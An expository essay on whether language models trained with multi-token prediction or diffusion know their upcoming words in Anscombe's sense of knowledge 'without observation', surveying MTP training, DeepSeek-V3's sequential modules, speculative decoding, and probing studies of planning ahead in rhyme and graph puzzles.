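# Multi-token prediction, diffusion language models and knowledge of one's own upcoming words

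## What would it mean for a model to know what it is writing without reading it?

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots, writes text by calculating how likely each possible continuation is, given the text so far. Most models write one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and use each piece as input for the next. A person writing a sentence can usually say what they are writing without looking at the page. Can a language model do something similar, or does it have to read what it has written to know what it is writing?

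In *Intention*, G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) held that people know what they are intentionally doing "without observation", a claim philosophers still dispute. An ordinary language model produces one word at a time, but engineers train some models to predict several upcoming words together and others to draft a whole block of text and revise it. These models must output some prediction of the later words before those words are on the page, which looks rather like the knowledge that a human writer has and an ordinary model lacks.

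### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Suppose a user says it looks like rain and asks for advice, and the model answers "Take an umbrella." We can treat the answer as four tokens: *Take*, *an*, *umbrella* and the full stop. The transcript is all the text so far, both the user's and the model's.

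To get from *Take* to *an*, the model processes the transcript. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position from the vectors at that position and the earlier ones, so the vector at *Take* comes to carry information about the rain and the request for advice as well. These vectors are the model's hidden states. From the last layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

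p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the model gives *an* a probability of 0.60, *a* 0.30, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over all other tokens (the figures are invented). The software running the model then samples a token, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities. If it draws *an*, it adds *an* to the transcript and runs the model again with that word included in the input. This time *umbrella* gets 0.95.

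A one-token-at-a-time model writes like this and was trained only to predict the next token. At each position in a large body of existing text, the training procedure adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The token after that does not affect the score for that position.

Here, "reading" a token means only taking it as input to the computation. The software also stores intermediate results from earlier positions, so a later step can draw on earlier hidden states as well as on the tokens. But those stored results depend only on the transcript, so the model would have computed the same hidden states if somebody else had typed the same words in the same places.

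### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

Anscombe introduces "observation" through the body. A man can usually say whether his knee is bent, and he does not rely on a tingle as the sign that it is. Anscombe is willing to speak of observation when a person's criterion for saying something is a separately describable sensation, and there is generally no such sensation for the position of one's limbs. Holton, in *Anscombe II*, objects that many people count the sense of bodily position as a form of perception, and that even some cases of sight, such as peripheral vision, fit the sensation test badly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, Anscombe means "without observation" to exclude inference too. A model that deduced from its earlier tokens what it must be in the middle of saying would therefore not know this without observation, and neither would a model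 that looked.

Knowledge without observation can still go wrong. Anscombe calls it knowledge, and not merely being able to say something, because a person can think they know and be mistaken, as when a man is sure that his legs are crossed and they are not. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, reads her as extending this pattern to action, with a difference. Anscombe imagines writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard when something goes wrong with the chalk and no legible words appear. On Teichman's reading, she could still say what she was writing, and the fault lay in how she carried it out. So an occasional mismatch between what a model announced and what it wrote would not be enough to deny it this kind of knowledge.

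Anscombe uses writing as an example, noting that someone can write with their eyes shut, less neatly, and still know what they are writing. Haddock, in *Knowledge Aided by Observation*, quotes her remark that observation is "merely an aid, as the eyes are an aid in writing". Li objects that a writer whose eyes are shut still feels the pen and paper, and doubts that anyone could write with every sense cut off. The best reply uses a distinction that Longworth (2019), in *Sharing Non-Observational Knowledge*, takes from Plato, between a cause and the conditions without which it could not operate. Socrates could not act on his decisions without bones and sinews, but they are not why he acts. Similarly, the feel of the pen may make writing possible without being how the writer knows what the words are. A language model that generates one token at a time cannot produce *umbrella* in the usual way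 without reading back *an*, but it does not follow that reading back is its only source of information about what it is writing.

Timing supports Anscombe here. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, describes a teacher who has planned what to write on the board. The teacher knows what the words will be before the chalk moves. Feedback from the muscles starts only once the movement does, and takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, so it cannot be the source of that knowledge.

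What the teacher knows depends on how one describes the action. In Anscombe's example, a man may be sawing a plank, sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise, all in one action. He may know what he is doing under some of these descriptions but not others. On this view, an action is intentional only under a description. Somebody who writes "Take an umbrella" knows that they are giving advice about the rain, but very likely doesn't know that they are writing fourteen letters. Newstead stresses that Anscombe typically has in mind knowledge of actions under broad descriptions, such as opening the window, and not of the fine movements involved.

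Anscombe identifies the descriptions under which an action is intentional by asking "Why?", in the sense in which the answer "gives a reason for acting" (quoted in Frey 2023). A person can reject the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that". The question also does not apply to movements a person knows of only by observing them, such as those of the gut. A person who answers "For no particular reason" does not reject the question. Anscombe compares this to answering "None" when asked how much money is in one's pocket. A person who writes *umbrella* can explain "because you told me it looked like rain", but they cannot give that sort of answer if they have to look at the page to learn what they wrote.

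Not everyone accepts that agents have this knowledge. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. The man may be making them intentionally while knowing only that he is trying to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of Anscombe answer that he does know he is making ten copies, since a person can be in the middle of doing something without being sure that the first attempt will succeed. Paul Grice argued that if people could form beliefs about their own actions with no prior evidence, deciding would be "licensed wishful thinking". He proposed instead that we infer what we are doing from the state of our will and what we know of our abilities. If Grice is right, a model that inferred its upcoming words from its own internal state would be doing much what people do, and would differ from them less than Anscombe's account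 suggests.

### The suspicion about models

The suspicion is that a model which picks a token and then reads it back learns what it is saying as a listener does. In the earlier example, after *Take*, the model gives *an* a probability of 0.60 and *a* a probability of 0.30. *Umbrella* will almost certainly follow *an*, while *coat* will probably follow *a*. A random number generator outside the network picks the token, so no hidden state can contain the outcome before the draw. If *an* is drawn, the model receives it just as it would receive a word the user had typed. People who say "Take an" normally say *an* because they mean to say *umbrella*, but the model may say *umbrella* because *an* happened to be drawn.

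The model also can't rely on a private memory of having meant the umbrella all along. A second copy given the same transcript would compute the same hidden states for the earlier positions, so it would have all the information the first copy has, even though it wrote none of the text.

A model could in a sense learn from the transcript that the words are its own, because chat software usually marks which turns belong to the model, but it would still be relying on reading. A case from Haddock shows why this falls short. A woman learns by observation that a bell is ringing and that a certain person is ringing it, and then realises that she is that person. She now knows something about herself, but only by observing somebody and then identifying herself as that person. If asked why she was ringing the bell, she could only say that she hadn't known she was. A model that reads *an* and gathers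 from the markers that the word is its own also knows this only through observation and identification.

The suspicion is weaker than it looks in some respects. At 0.95 the outcome of the draw is nearly certain, and an operator can remove chance completely by having the software always take the most probable token. Under a broad enough description, the draw made no difference, since the model was giving advice about the rain whether it wrote about an umbrella or a coat. People also often start a sentence knowing what they want to get across but not which words they will use. The model also differs from a listener in that its next word comes from its own probabilities, while a listener's expectations have no influence on what the speaker says. Anscombe describes practical knowledge, an agent's knowledge of their own intentional action, as "the cause of what it understands", and a model's forecast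 of its own text has at least that much in common with it.

### Why predicting several tokens might matter

Ordinary training does not directly require a model to work out *umbrella* while the transcript still ends at *Take*. The model may do so anyway, because some information about the coming noun helps it choose between *an* and *a*. But any such foresight is a by-product, and it stays in the hidden states.

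Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one. From the hidden state at *Take*, extra outputs called prediction heads give probabilities for *an*, *umbrella* and the full stop, and training compares each prediction with the actual text. A diffusion language model starts from a masked or random block of text and fills it in over repeated passes, predicting all the positions in the block together. Both kinds of model output explicit predictions of later text before writing it, so researchers don't have to extract those predictions from the model's internal vectors. These outputs are a sensible place to look for anything resembling the teacher's knowledge of what will go on the board.

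There are still reasons for caution. With the figures above, the chance that *umbrella* appears two places after *Take* by way of *an* is 0.60 × 0.95, or 0.57, and alternatives such as "Take your umbrella" add a little. Until the word after *Take* is drawn, an accurate forecast cannot be much more definite than that, however many words ahead the model is trained to predict. A good listener can also finish other people's sentences, and a model that has learned from other people's writing how such sentences usually end might be doing no more than this when it predicts its own.

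### Four questions to keep apart

The question "Does the model know what it is about to write?" combines several questions that need different evidence. One is whether anything in the model represents the upcoming text at all. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to see what it can recover from them. If a probe can tell from the hidden state at *Take* whether the later noun will be *umbrella* or *coat*, that state contains information about the noun.

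McGinn's *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention* recalls an example from Wittgenstein, who taught Anscombe. Someone watches another person write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and exclaims "Now I can go on!" Perhaps the formula n² + n − 1 has occurred to him. But it might have occurred to him without his understanding it, and he might have understood the series with no formula in mind. His ability to continue the series, against a background of training in arithmetic, entitles him to the exclamation, and he needs no evidence about what he will do next. By the same reasoning, a model could have a complete sentence stored in a hidden state without knowing what it was going to say, or could know without having one stored.

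A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so a successful probe doesn't show that the representation affects the output. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden state so that it represents a coat, and see whether the model now writes *a* instead of *an*. For Anscombe's purposes the representation must affect the output, because knowledge that made no difference to the action could not be its cause.

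Another question is whether the model can report what it is about to write. One could stop it at *Take* and ask what it was going to recommend. A correct answer would be weak evidence, since anyone who had seen the remark about rain might guess an umbrella. To reflect what the model already knew, the report would have to depend on the representation that was going to shape the text, rather than on a new guess from the transcript. The model would also be writing the report by the same process it uses for all its other text.

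A model that passed on all three counts might have knowledge without observation, but still not the kind Anscombe was after. Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’*, argues that her opening example of the bent knee is badly suited to explaining practical knowledge, and Longworth's distinction shows why. The knee's position is already there and gives rise to the knowledge of it, whereas an agent's knowledge of an intentional action helps to bring the action about. A model with dependable access to its own upcoming words might have something like the sense of where one's legs are. For it to have more than that, Anscombe's question "Why?" would have to apply to what it writes. "Because *an* came up" would not answer that question, since it gives only a cause. "Because it looks like rain" would answer it, provided that the rain really was the model's reason.

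## How is a model trained to predict several tokens at once?

Ordinary training and multi-token prediction (MTP) both score a model's predictions against existing text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its computations) to improve the score. With MTP, the score at *Take* depends on the prediction for *an* and also on those for *umbrella* and the full stop.

### Two losses

The score is a loss, so lower is better. Each prediction costs −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token actually found in the text. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as p approaches 0. If x₁…xₜ is the text up to position t, the next-token loss adds up one such cost per position:

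L₁ = −Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ)

The MTP loss adds up n costs per position, one for each of the next n tokens:

Lₙ = −Σₜ Σᵢ log p(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁…xₜ), with i running from 1 to n

Suppose that at *Take* the model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to *an* as the next token, 0.57 to *umbrella* as the second and 0.70 to the full stop as the third (these figures are also invented). With natural logarithms, the next-token loss at this position is 0.51. The three-token loss is 0.51 + 0.56 + 0.36, or 1.43, and training can now reduce it by improving the forecast of *umbrella*. The part after the bar is the same in both formulas, so the model has to make that forecast from text that ends at *Take*.

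Engineers first tried multi-token prediction to make generation faster. Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018), in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, gave a translation model extra outputs for later positions so that it could draft several words at once. In 2020 Qi and colleagues used a similar objective in ProphetNet to make the model better, not just faster. They argued that it would encourage planning and keep the model from fitting only local patterns. However, Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025) point out in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* that ProphetNet is hard to scale up because its attention mechanism becomes computationally demanding in large models as the number of predicted tokens grows.

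### A shared trunk with separate heads

*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that made MTP popular. Most of the network is a shared trunk, which turns the text so far into one hidden state per position. The trunk feeds n prediction heads, each a single further layer. One head predicts the next token, another the token after it, and so on. The heads all use the same hidden state at the same time, and none receives another's prediction. Since all the heads depend on the trunk, training pushes the trunk to put information about *umbrella* into the hidden state at *Take*.

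When the trained model generates text, the software normally uses only the next-token head and drops the others. The model can then write one token at a time, just as an ordinary language model does, without explicitly predicting later words. Any foresight it gained from the training would be in its hidden states.

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on computer code and tested them on two collections of short programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

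| Parameters | MBPP, next-token | MBPP, four-token | HumanEval, next-token | HumanEval, four-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

MTP hurt the two smallest models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the four-token model did slightly better on the first attempt but worse with a hundred attempts. The largest model solved 17% more MBPP problems and 12% more HumanEval problems than its next-token counterpart. The comparison slightly favours the next-token models, because each extra head replaced a layer of the trunk. When the four-token model generates text without its extra heads, it uses three fewer layers than the next-token model.

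The benefits were less consistent outside programming. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote better summaries, but on multiple-choice tests in ordinary language it did no better with two-token training and slightly worse with four-token training. On school mathematics problems, two-token training helped after 200 billion tokens of text but hurt after 500 billion. Predicting further ahead was not always better. Among the models trained on code to predict one, two, four, six or eight tokens, four worked best on MBPP and HumanEval, and six worked best on a harder set of problems.

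Small models may need an easier start. In *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025) trained models of 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, either adding heads one at a time or starting with all of them and removing them one at a time. Removing heads gave better next-token predictions than keeping all four throughout, though models that read ordinary tokens still did not outperform plain next-token training. It also left the models almost unable to draft several tokens at once. MTP can therefore improve a model's next-token predictions without leaving it able to make usable predictions of later tokens.

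### The "New Angeles" problem

Suppose that a text has reached the name of a city, and that "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. Treat each name as two tokens. The best possible next-token head gives *New* and *Los* 0.5 each, and the best possible head for the token after that gives *York* and *Angeles* 0.5 each. Both heads are exactly right. But because they make their predictions separately, the probability they jointly give to a pair is the product of two halves:

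| Pair | True probability | From two separate heads |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Los Angeles | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 0.25 |
| Los York | 0 | 0.25 |

The two heads together assign half the probability to cities that do not exist. More training cannot fix this, since neither head has anything left to learn. Each head's prediction has one bit of uncertainty, so the lowest loss the pair can reach is two bits. Predicting the whole name together would lower that minimum to one bit, because if the first word is *New*, the second must be *York*.

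Gloeckle and colleagues speculate that this double counting may explain why MTP helps. Information that two tokens share counts twice in the two-token loss, so they suggest that training puts more weight on the tokens that the rest of the text depends on.

But the double counting does not force the hidden state to encode how the tokens depend on each other. Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) show this in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* with a string of seven bits. The first four are random. If the fourth is 1, the last three copy the first three, and if it is 0, they copy them with each bit flipped. After a model has read 1, 0, 1, the string can continue only as 1101 or 0010. Yet each of the next four bits, taken separately, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so four ideal heads give all sixteen four-bit sequences a probability of 1/16. The two that can occur get only 1/8 of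 the total probability. The heads would predict just as well if the hidden state had discarded the first three bits.

Separate forecasts for each position therefore don't amount to a forecast of a sequence. Anscombe's writer at the blackboard knows the sentence "I am a fool", not merely which words are likely in each position. The difference hardly matters where only one continuation is plausible. Once *Los* is on the page, for example, a head that gives *Angeles* a probability of 0.99 is as good as any. The difference matters where several continuations are plausible, because there knowing what one is about to write would amount to more than knowing how such sentences usually go.

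### DeepSeek-V3 and the causal chain

DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, avoided the problem in its model DeepSeek-V3 by predicting the extra tokens in order. The main model predicts the next token as usual. A small extra module then combines the main model's hidden state with that next token, passes the result through one more layer and predicts the following token. In the umbrella example, the module receives the hidden state at *Take* together with *an*, and predicts *umbrella*. Further modules could predict later tokens in the same way, each taking in one more token.

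The company calls this keeping "the complete causal chain". With *New* as an input, a module can give *York* nearly all the probability, which makes "New Angeles" unlikely. The input comes from the existing text during training and from the token just drawn when the model writes. The module's forecast is coherent because it depends on the earlier token, and this same dependence made the one-token-at-a-time model look like a listener to its own words.

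According to DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek-V3 used a prediction depth of one, meaning that each position predicts the next token and one more. DeepSeek gave the extra prediction a weight of 0.3 in the loss for the first 10 trillion tokens of training and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, write instead that the model learned to predict the next three tokens.

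The report gave two reasons for including MTP. Each position supplies more to learn from, and MTP "may enable the model to pre-plan its representations", which would help it predict later tokens. The tests measured only how well the finished models perform with the MTP module removed. Training with MTP raised the success rate on HumanEval from 20.7% to 26.8% in a model with 15.7 billion parameters, and from 44.5% to 53.7% in one with 228.7 billion. Gains on most other tests were smaller, and the larger model dropped about a point on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The overall improvement could come from planning ahead or just from learning more from the same text, so these tests don't establish that the models plan.

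Ahn and colleagues think the design weakens the main model's incentive to plan. Each module can use the hidden states of the whole preceding text as well as the tokens it is given, so it can predict *umbrella* even if the main model did not prepare the word at *Take*.

Other companies followed DeepSeek. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, October 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Moonshot's Kimi K3, GLM-5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the current models trained with MTP. The practice may not last, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped it in favour of DSpark, a separate drafting component that DeepSeek trains after the main model is finished.

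### Changing what the model has to predict

Gerontopoulos and colleagues train a model to predict later tokens without adding extra heads. During training they insert additional tokens, called registers, between the ordinary ones, and each register has to predict the token some number of steps ahead. Like a masked position in a diffusion model, a register holds a place without supplying a word. Registers can use the earlier text, but ordinary tokens cannot use the registers, so the software can leave the registers out when the model writes. Any benefit must therefore come through the parameters they share. The method suits models that already exist. When Gerontopoulos and colleagues trained two such models on mathematics problems, registers gave better results than either ordinary fine-tuning or added heads. Gloeckle and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant gain from adding four-token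 prediction to Llama 2, which Meta had trained in the ordinary way.

Joint prediction, proposed by Ahn and colleagues, feeds in the intervening tokens as DeepSeek's method does, but withholds the rest of the text. To predict *umbrella*, a very small component receives only the hidden state at *Take* and the token *an*, so any information about the rain must come from that hidden state. This comes closest to training the model to hold a forecast of a sequence, because the hidden state must contain what is needed for either continuation, *umbrella* after *an* or *coat* after *a*. The evidence so far is thin. The method succeeded on artificial path-finding puzzles, but it slightly worsened the next-token loss of a language model with 162 million parameters, from 3.06 to between 3.10 and 3.12.

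Zuhri and colleagues argue that predicting the exact token several steps ahead is too hard to be useful training. When they trained a tiny model with sixteen heads, the loss rose steadily with distance. They instead have the model rank upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear. With a window of four tokens, the target at *Take* gives *an* a score of 3, *umbrella* 2 and the full stop 1, and excludes every token that does not appear in the window. A model can do well at this by ranking *umbrella* high without predicting its exact position. At 7 billion parameters, the ranking model beat next-token training and both kinds of MTP on seven of nine standard language tests. The DeepSeek-style model in this comparison, which predicted four tokens, solved only 7.5% of a set of school mathematics problems after further training on mathematics, against 53.5% for the next-token model. Teoh also trained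 a sequential model to predict four tokens in all and saw no such collapse, so the problem is probably a detail of the set-up rather than the design itself.

Teoh's own proposal, Soft-MTP, changes what the extra predictions have to match. Suppose a module that has received *Take* and *an* gives *umbrella* a probability of 0.80, while the main model, once it has read the same words, gives it 0.95. If the training text does say *umbrella*, the module's error is 0.80 − 1, or −0.20. That splits into two parts:

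(0.80 − 0.95) + (0.95 − 1) = −0.15 − 0.05

The −0.15 is the difference between the module and the main model, and the −0.05 is the difference between the main model and the text. If the text said "Take an aspirin" instead, the first difference would still be −0.15, but the second would become +0.95, and ordinary MTP would lower the module's probability for *umbrella*. Teoh found that the second, noisier part made up about 80% of the MTP training signal reaching the trunk. Soft-MTP removes this part from the signal to both the trunk and the modules, so the rest moves the modules towards the main model's predictions.

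In models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the effects were small but consistent. The main model accepted about 2% more of the modules' drafted tokens per check, and average accuracy at the largest size rose from 56.8% to 57.3%, compared with 56.75% for plain next-token training. For the question of self-knowledge, the change of training target matters more than these gains. A Soft-MTP module learns to forecast what the main model would predict, whereas an ordinary MTP head learns to forecast how other people's sentences continue. The Soft-MTP module is still trained on text written by other people, however.

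### Drafting and checking

Nobody has to throw the extra heads away. They can speed up writing through speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, worked out for a large model paired with a small one. The method relies on the fact that a model can compute probabilities for many positions in a single run, provided the tokens are already there. Such a run often takes little longer than a run for one token, because the hardware spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory. One round goes like this:

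1. A cheap predictor drafts the next few tokens.
2. The main model runs once over the transcript and the draft together, and computes its own probabilities at every drafted position.
3. The software goes through the draft from left to right. If the main model's probability p for a drafted token is at least as high as the drafter's probability q, the token stays. If p is lower, it stays with probability p/q.
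4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from what is left of the main model's probabilities after subtracting the drafter's, rescaled to add up to 1. If it rejects nothing, it draws one further token from the main model's probabilities, which the same run has already supplied.

The rule in the last two steps makes the output match the main model's probabilities exactly. As before, the main model's probabilities for the token after *Take* are 0.60 for *an*, 0.30 for *a* and 0.10 for everything else. Suppose the drafter is overconfident and gives *an* 0.80, *a* 0.15 and everything else 0.05. It drafts *an* 80% of the time, and the software keeps it with probability 0.60/0.80, so *an* is the output in 60% of all cases. In the 20% that end in rejection, the software draws the replacement in proportion to the amounts by which the main model's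 probabilities exceed the drafter's. These are 0.15 for *a* and 0.05 for the rest, so the replacement is *a* three times out of four. That adds 0.15 to the 0.15 of cases in which the drafter proposed *a*, for a total of 0.30, which equals the main model's probability.

Stern and colleagues described an earlier version of this method for software that always picks the most probable token. In their example, the heads separately draft "in", "the" and "bus". The main model also predicts "in" and "the", but after "in the" its most probable word is "car", so the software keeps the first two words and starts again from there. This check catches errors like "New Angeles" before they appear in the output. A model trained with MTP can draft for itself. With three drafting heads, the 7-billion-parameter models of Gloeckle and colleagues wrote code 3.0 times as fast and ordinary text 2.7 times as fast.

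The acceptance rate is the probability that a drafted token passes the check. In the example it is 0.80, found by taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token and adding the results (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05). If the rate α is the same at every position and the drafter proposes γ tokens, one run of the main model yields on average (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens. DeepSeek reports that its main model accepts 85 to 90% of the second tokens that the module drafts. With one drafted token the formula reduces to 1 + α, which gives 1.85 to 1.90 tokens per run. This is consistent with the speed DeepSeek measured, 1.8 times normal.

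That figure measures how closely the drafter's probabilities match those of the main model once the main model has read the draft up to that point. It is not the share of its own words that DeepSeek-V3 knows in advance. Much of any text is predictable, so even a drafter with no access to the main model's hidden states can match a good deal of it. Leviathan and colleagues got a rate of about 0.2 on English-to-German translation using just a table of which token tends to follow which. An average of 85 to 90% could also hide failures at the few points where more than one continuation was plausible.

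The draft also doesn't influence what the text is likely to say. The check restores the main model's own probabilities whatever the drafter proposes, so an operator could replace the MTP heads with that table and get the same range of texts with the same frequencies, only more slowly. On Anscombe's account, practical knowledge has to be a cause of what it knows, but a forecast used this way isn't even a partial cause of what it forecasts. The draft can influence the text if the check is looser. Stern and colleagues also tried accepting any drafted word that was among the main model's two most probable choices, which let the draft determine some of the words in the translation. With ten predictions at a time, their translation model then accepted 5.67 words per round instead of 4.95, and a standard measure of translation quality fell from 25.6 to 25.0.

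## Does this training make a model look further ahead than ordinary training does?

MTP may leave a model's hidden states with more information about upcoming text, even after engineers remove the extra heads. An ordinary model's hidden states also contain some of this information, so what matters is how much MTP adds.

### What ordinary models already hold

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to use a single hidden state from GPT-J-6B, a model trained to predict one token at a time, to predict the model's upcoming tokens. At some layers, their predictions matched its later output more than 48% of the time.

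*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a hidden state would contain information about later tokens when training scores it only on the next one. In the first, called pre-caching, the model prepares for later tokens. When it predicts *umbrella*, it draws on its stored results from *Take* through attention, which lets one position take in information from earlier ones. An error in predicting *umbrella* can therefore lead training to change what the model computes at *Take*. In the second, called breadcrumbs, the model doesn't prepare for later tokens, but the information that helps it predict *an*, such as the remark about rain, also happens to help with *umbrella*.

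"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether ordinary training teaches a model to pre-cache, which means computing things at one position that are useful only for later words, or whether the computation that helps predict the next word also happens to help with later ones. It uses "myopic" training, which stops errors at later positions from changing the computation at earlier ones. This training doesn't reward pre-caching, so if a myopic model does nearly as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary model can't have been gaining much from pre-caching. The paper found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but more in larger models.

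Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that pre-caching matters even in tiny models when they have to write coherent children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, although the myopic models represented grammar about as well as the ordinary ones.

They then examined Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They removed individual features, which are directions in the hidden state that represent some property of the text, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They also trained a map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from hidden states. The features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less to this map than the features that helped predict the next token. So most of the information about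 upcoming tokens that researchers can read out of an ordinary model seems to be breadcrumbs, meaning information computed for the next token that also helps with later ones, and most of what the model stores for later use seems not to identify the upcoming tokens. For example, a record that a bracket is still open may matter many tokens later without identifying the next few words.

In ordinary prose, models don't look far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three models continue passages of general text and trained probes to predict the token each model would write a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight places ahead, probes on every layer did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

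### When the text has to rhyme

Ma and Rui found a stronger signal when they gave models a task that constrained a later word. A typical prompt was the first line of a couplet, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the model had to write a second line that rhymed. Although the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, a probe on the hidden state at the line break predicted it far better than the eight-place probe had predicted tokens in prose. The signal was clearest in the largest models.

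To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran each one on pairs of prompts that called for different rhymes, such as *fright* and *fear*. They copied the hidden state at one position from one run into the other and counted how often the new line took the other rhyme. Copying the state at the rhyme word worked well in all but the smallest models. Copying it at the line break worked in only one of fourteen models, Gemma-3-27B, which switched rhymes 67% of the time when they copied the state at every layer. The other thirteen never switched more than 7% of the time.

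In those thirteen models, the information at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme, even when a probe could read it well. The models looked back at the word *fright* in the text when they had to produce the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, five small attention components move the rhyme information to the line break at around layer 30, and later steps use it there. Ma and Rui note that an earlier analysis had found signs of a similar move in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

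Even Gemma-3-27B may not have selected a specific word at the line break, because the experiment counted any word with the right sound as a success. For example, after a swap from *doom* to *dread*, one model's line ended in "a creaking bed". This shows that a hidden state controlled the rhyme, but the model could have selected *bed* later.

### Getting several tokens from an ordinary model

Engineers can also get an ordinary model to output later tokens itself. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, a 2025 paper from Apple, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues gave a model the question "what is two plus two?" followed by meaningless placeholder tokens. The words of its normal answer, "two plus two equals four", were all among its 200 highest-ranked predictions for the placeholder positions, out of a vocabulary that usually exceeds 100,000 tokens in current models.

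Samragh and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do this better. They froze its original parameters and added small adapters that act only at the placeholders, so its ordinary next-token predictions could not change. After training, the correct tokens moved into the top ten. A small extra network also chose each token based partly on the one before it, which helps to avoid combinations like "New Angeles". With eight placeholders, the model could produce at most nine tokens per run. It kept an average of 3.17 after checking, with 5.35 on programming problems, 5.22 on school mathematics and only 1.91 on a set of factual questions. Even adapters of the smallest possible size gave a useful speed-up. Samragh and colleagues conclude that the original model already had substantial knowledge of future tokens, which the adapters only had to organise.

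*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (Goel, Gagrani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no training. Its placeholder is the average of the vectors for the tokens in the prompt. With two placeholders, four Llama and Qwen models produced between 1.63 and 1.74 tokens per run. One of those is the ordinary next token, so the placeholders contributed about 0.7. They were helped by the method proposing several candidates for each position, only one of which had to be right. A third placeholder made the results worse. It left fewer candidates for each position within the same computing budget, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 1.71 to 1.57 tokens per run.

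These results don't quite show that the model's hidden states already contained the later tokens. A placeholder passes through every layer and can draw on the whole text, so the model may compute the forecast there and might not have made it otherwise. On the same Llama model, a rival method that drafts by reusing word sequences it has already met reached 1.64 tokens per run, not far below the placeholder method's 1.71. It is safer to conclude that an ordinary model can forecast a token or more beyond the next one when given a placeholder in which to do so.

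### A puzzle that ordinary training fails

In most prose, a model can predict the next word well without working out what comes much later. To test for planning, researchers use puzzles in which the first token of the answer depends on how the answer ends. In the best known, the star graph, several arms lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. It receives the links in shuffled order, and the numbers that label the points change from puzzle to puzzle, so it can't rely on having seen them before.

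*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example. The model must find a path from 3 to 0 using the links 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. These links form two arms, 3→7→2 and 3→6→0, so after the 3 the model should write 6 and then 0.

A solver working forwards has to choose between 7 and 6, and nothing about either number shows which is right. Working backwards is easy, because the only link to 0 comes from 6, and the only link to 6 comes from 3. So the first step must be 6.

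Ordinary training makes this easy method hard to learn because the model always sees the correct earlier tokens. Once it has seen the 6, it can find the link that starts with 6 and copy the other end to get the 0, without using the goal. In an arm of five points, the same look-up gives three of the four tokens after the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

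The look-up leaves only the first step unsolved. With two arms, guessing that step gives a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69, and the loss on every other token is almost zero. The model then has to learn the entire backward search from that one token. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) describes the shortcut as absorbing the rest of the supervision. If the model had to predict the later steps without seeing the earlier ones, the loss on those steps would also train it to work out which arm was the right one.

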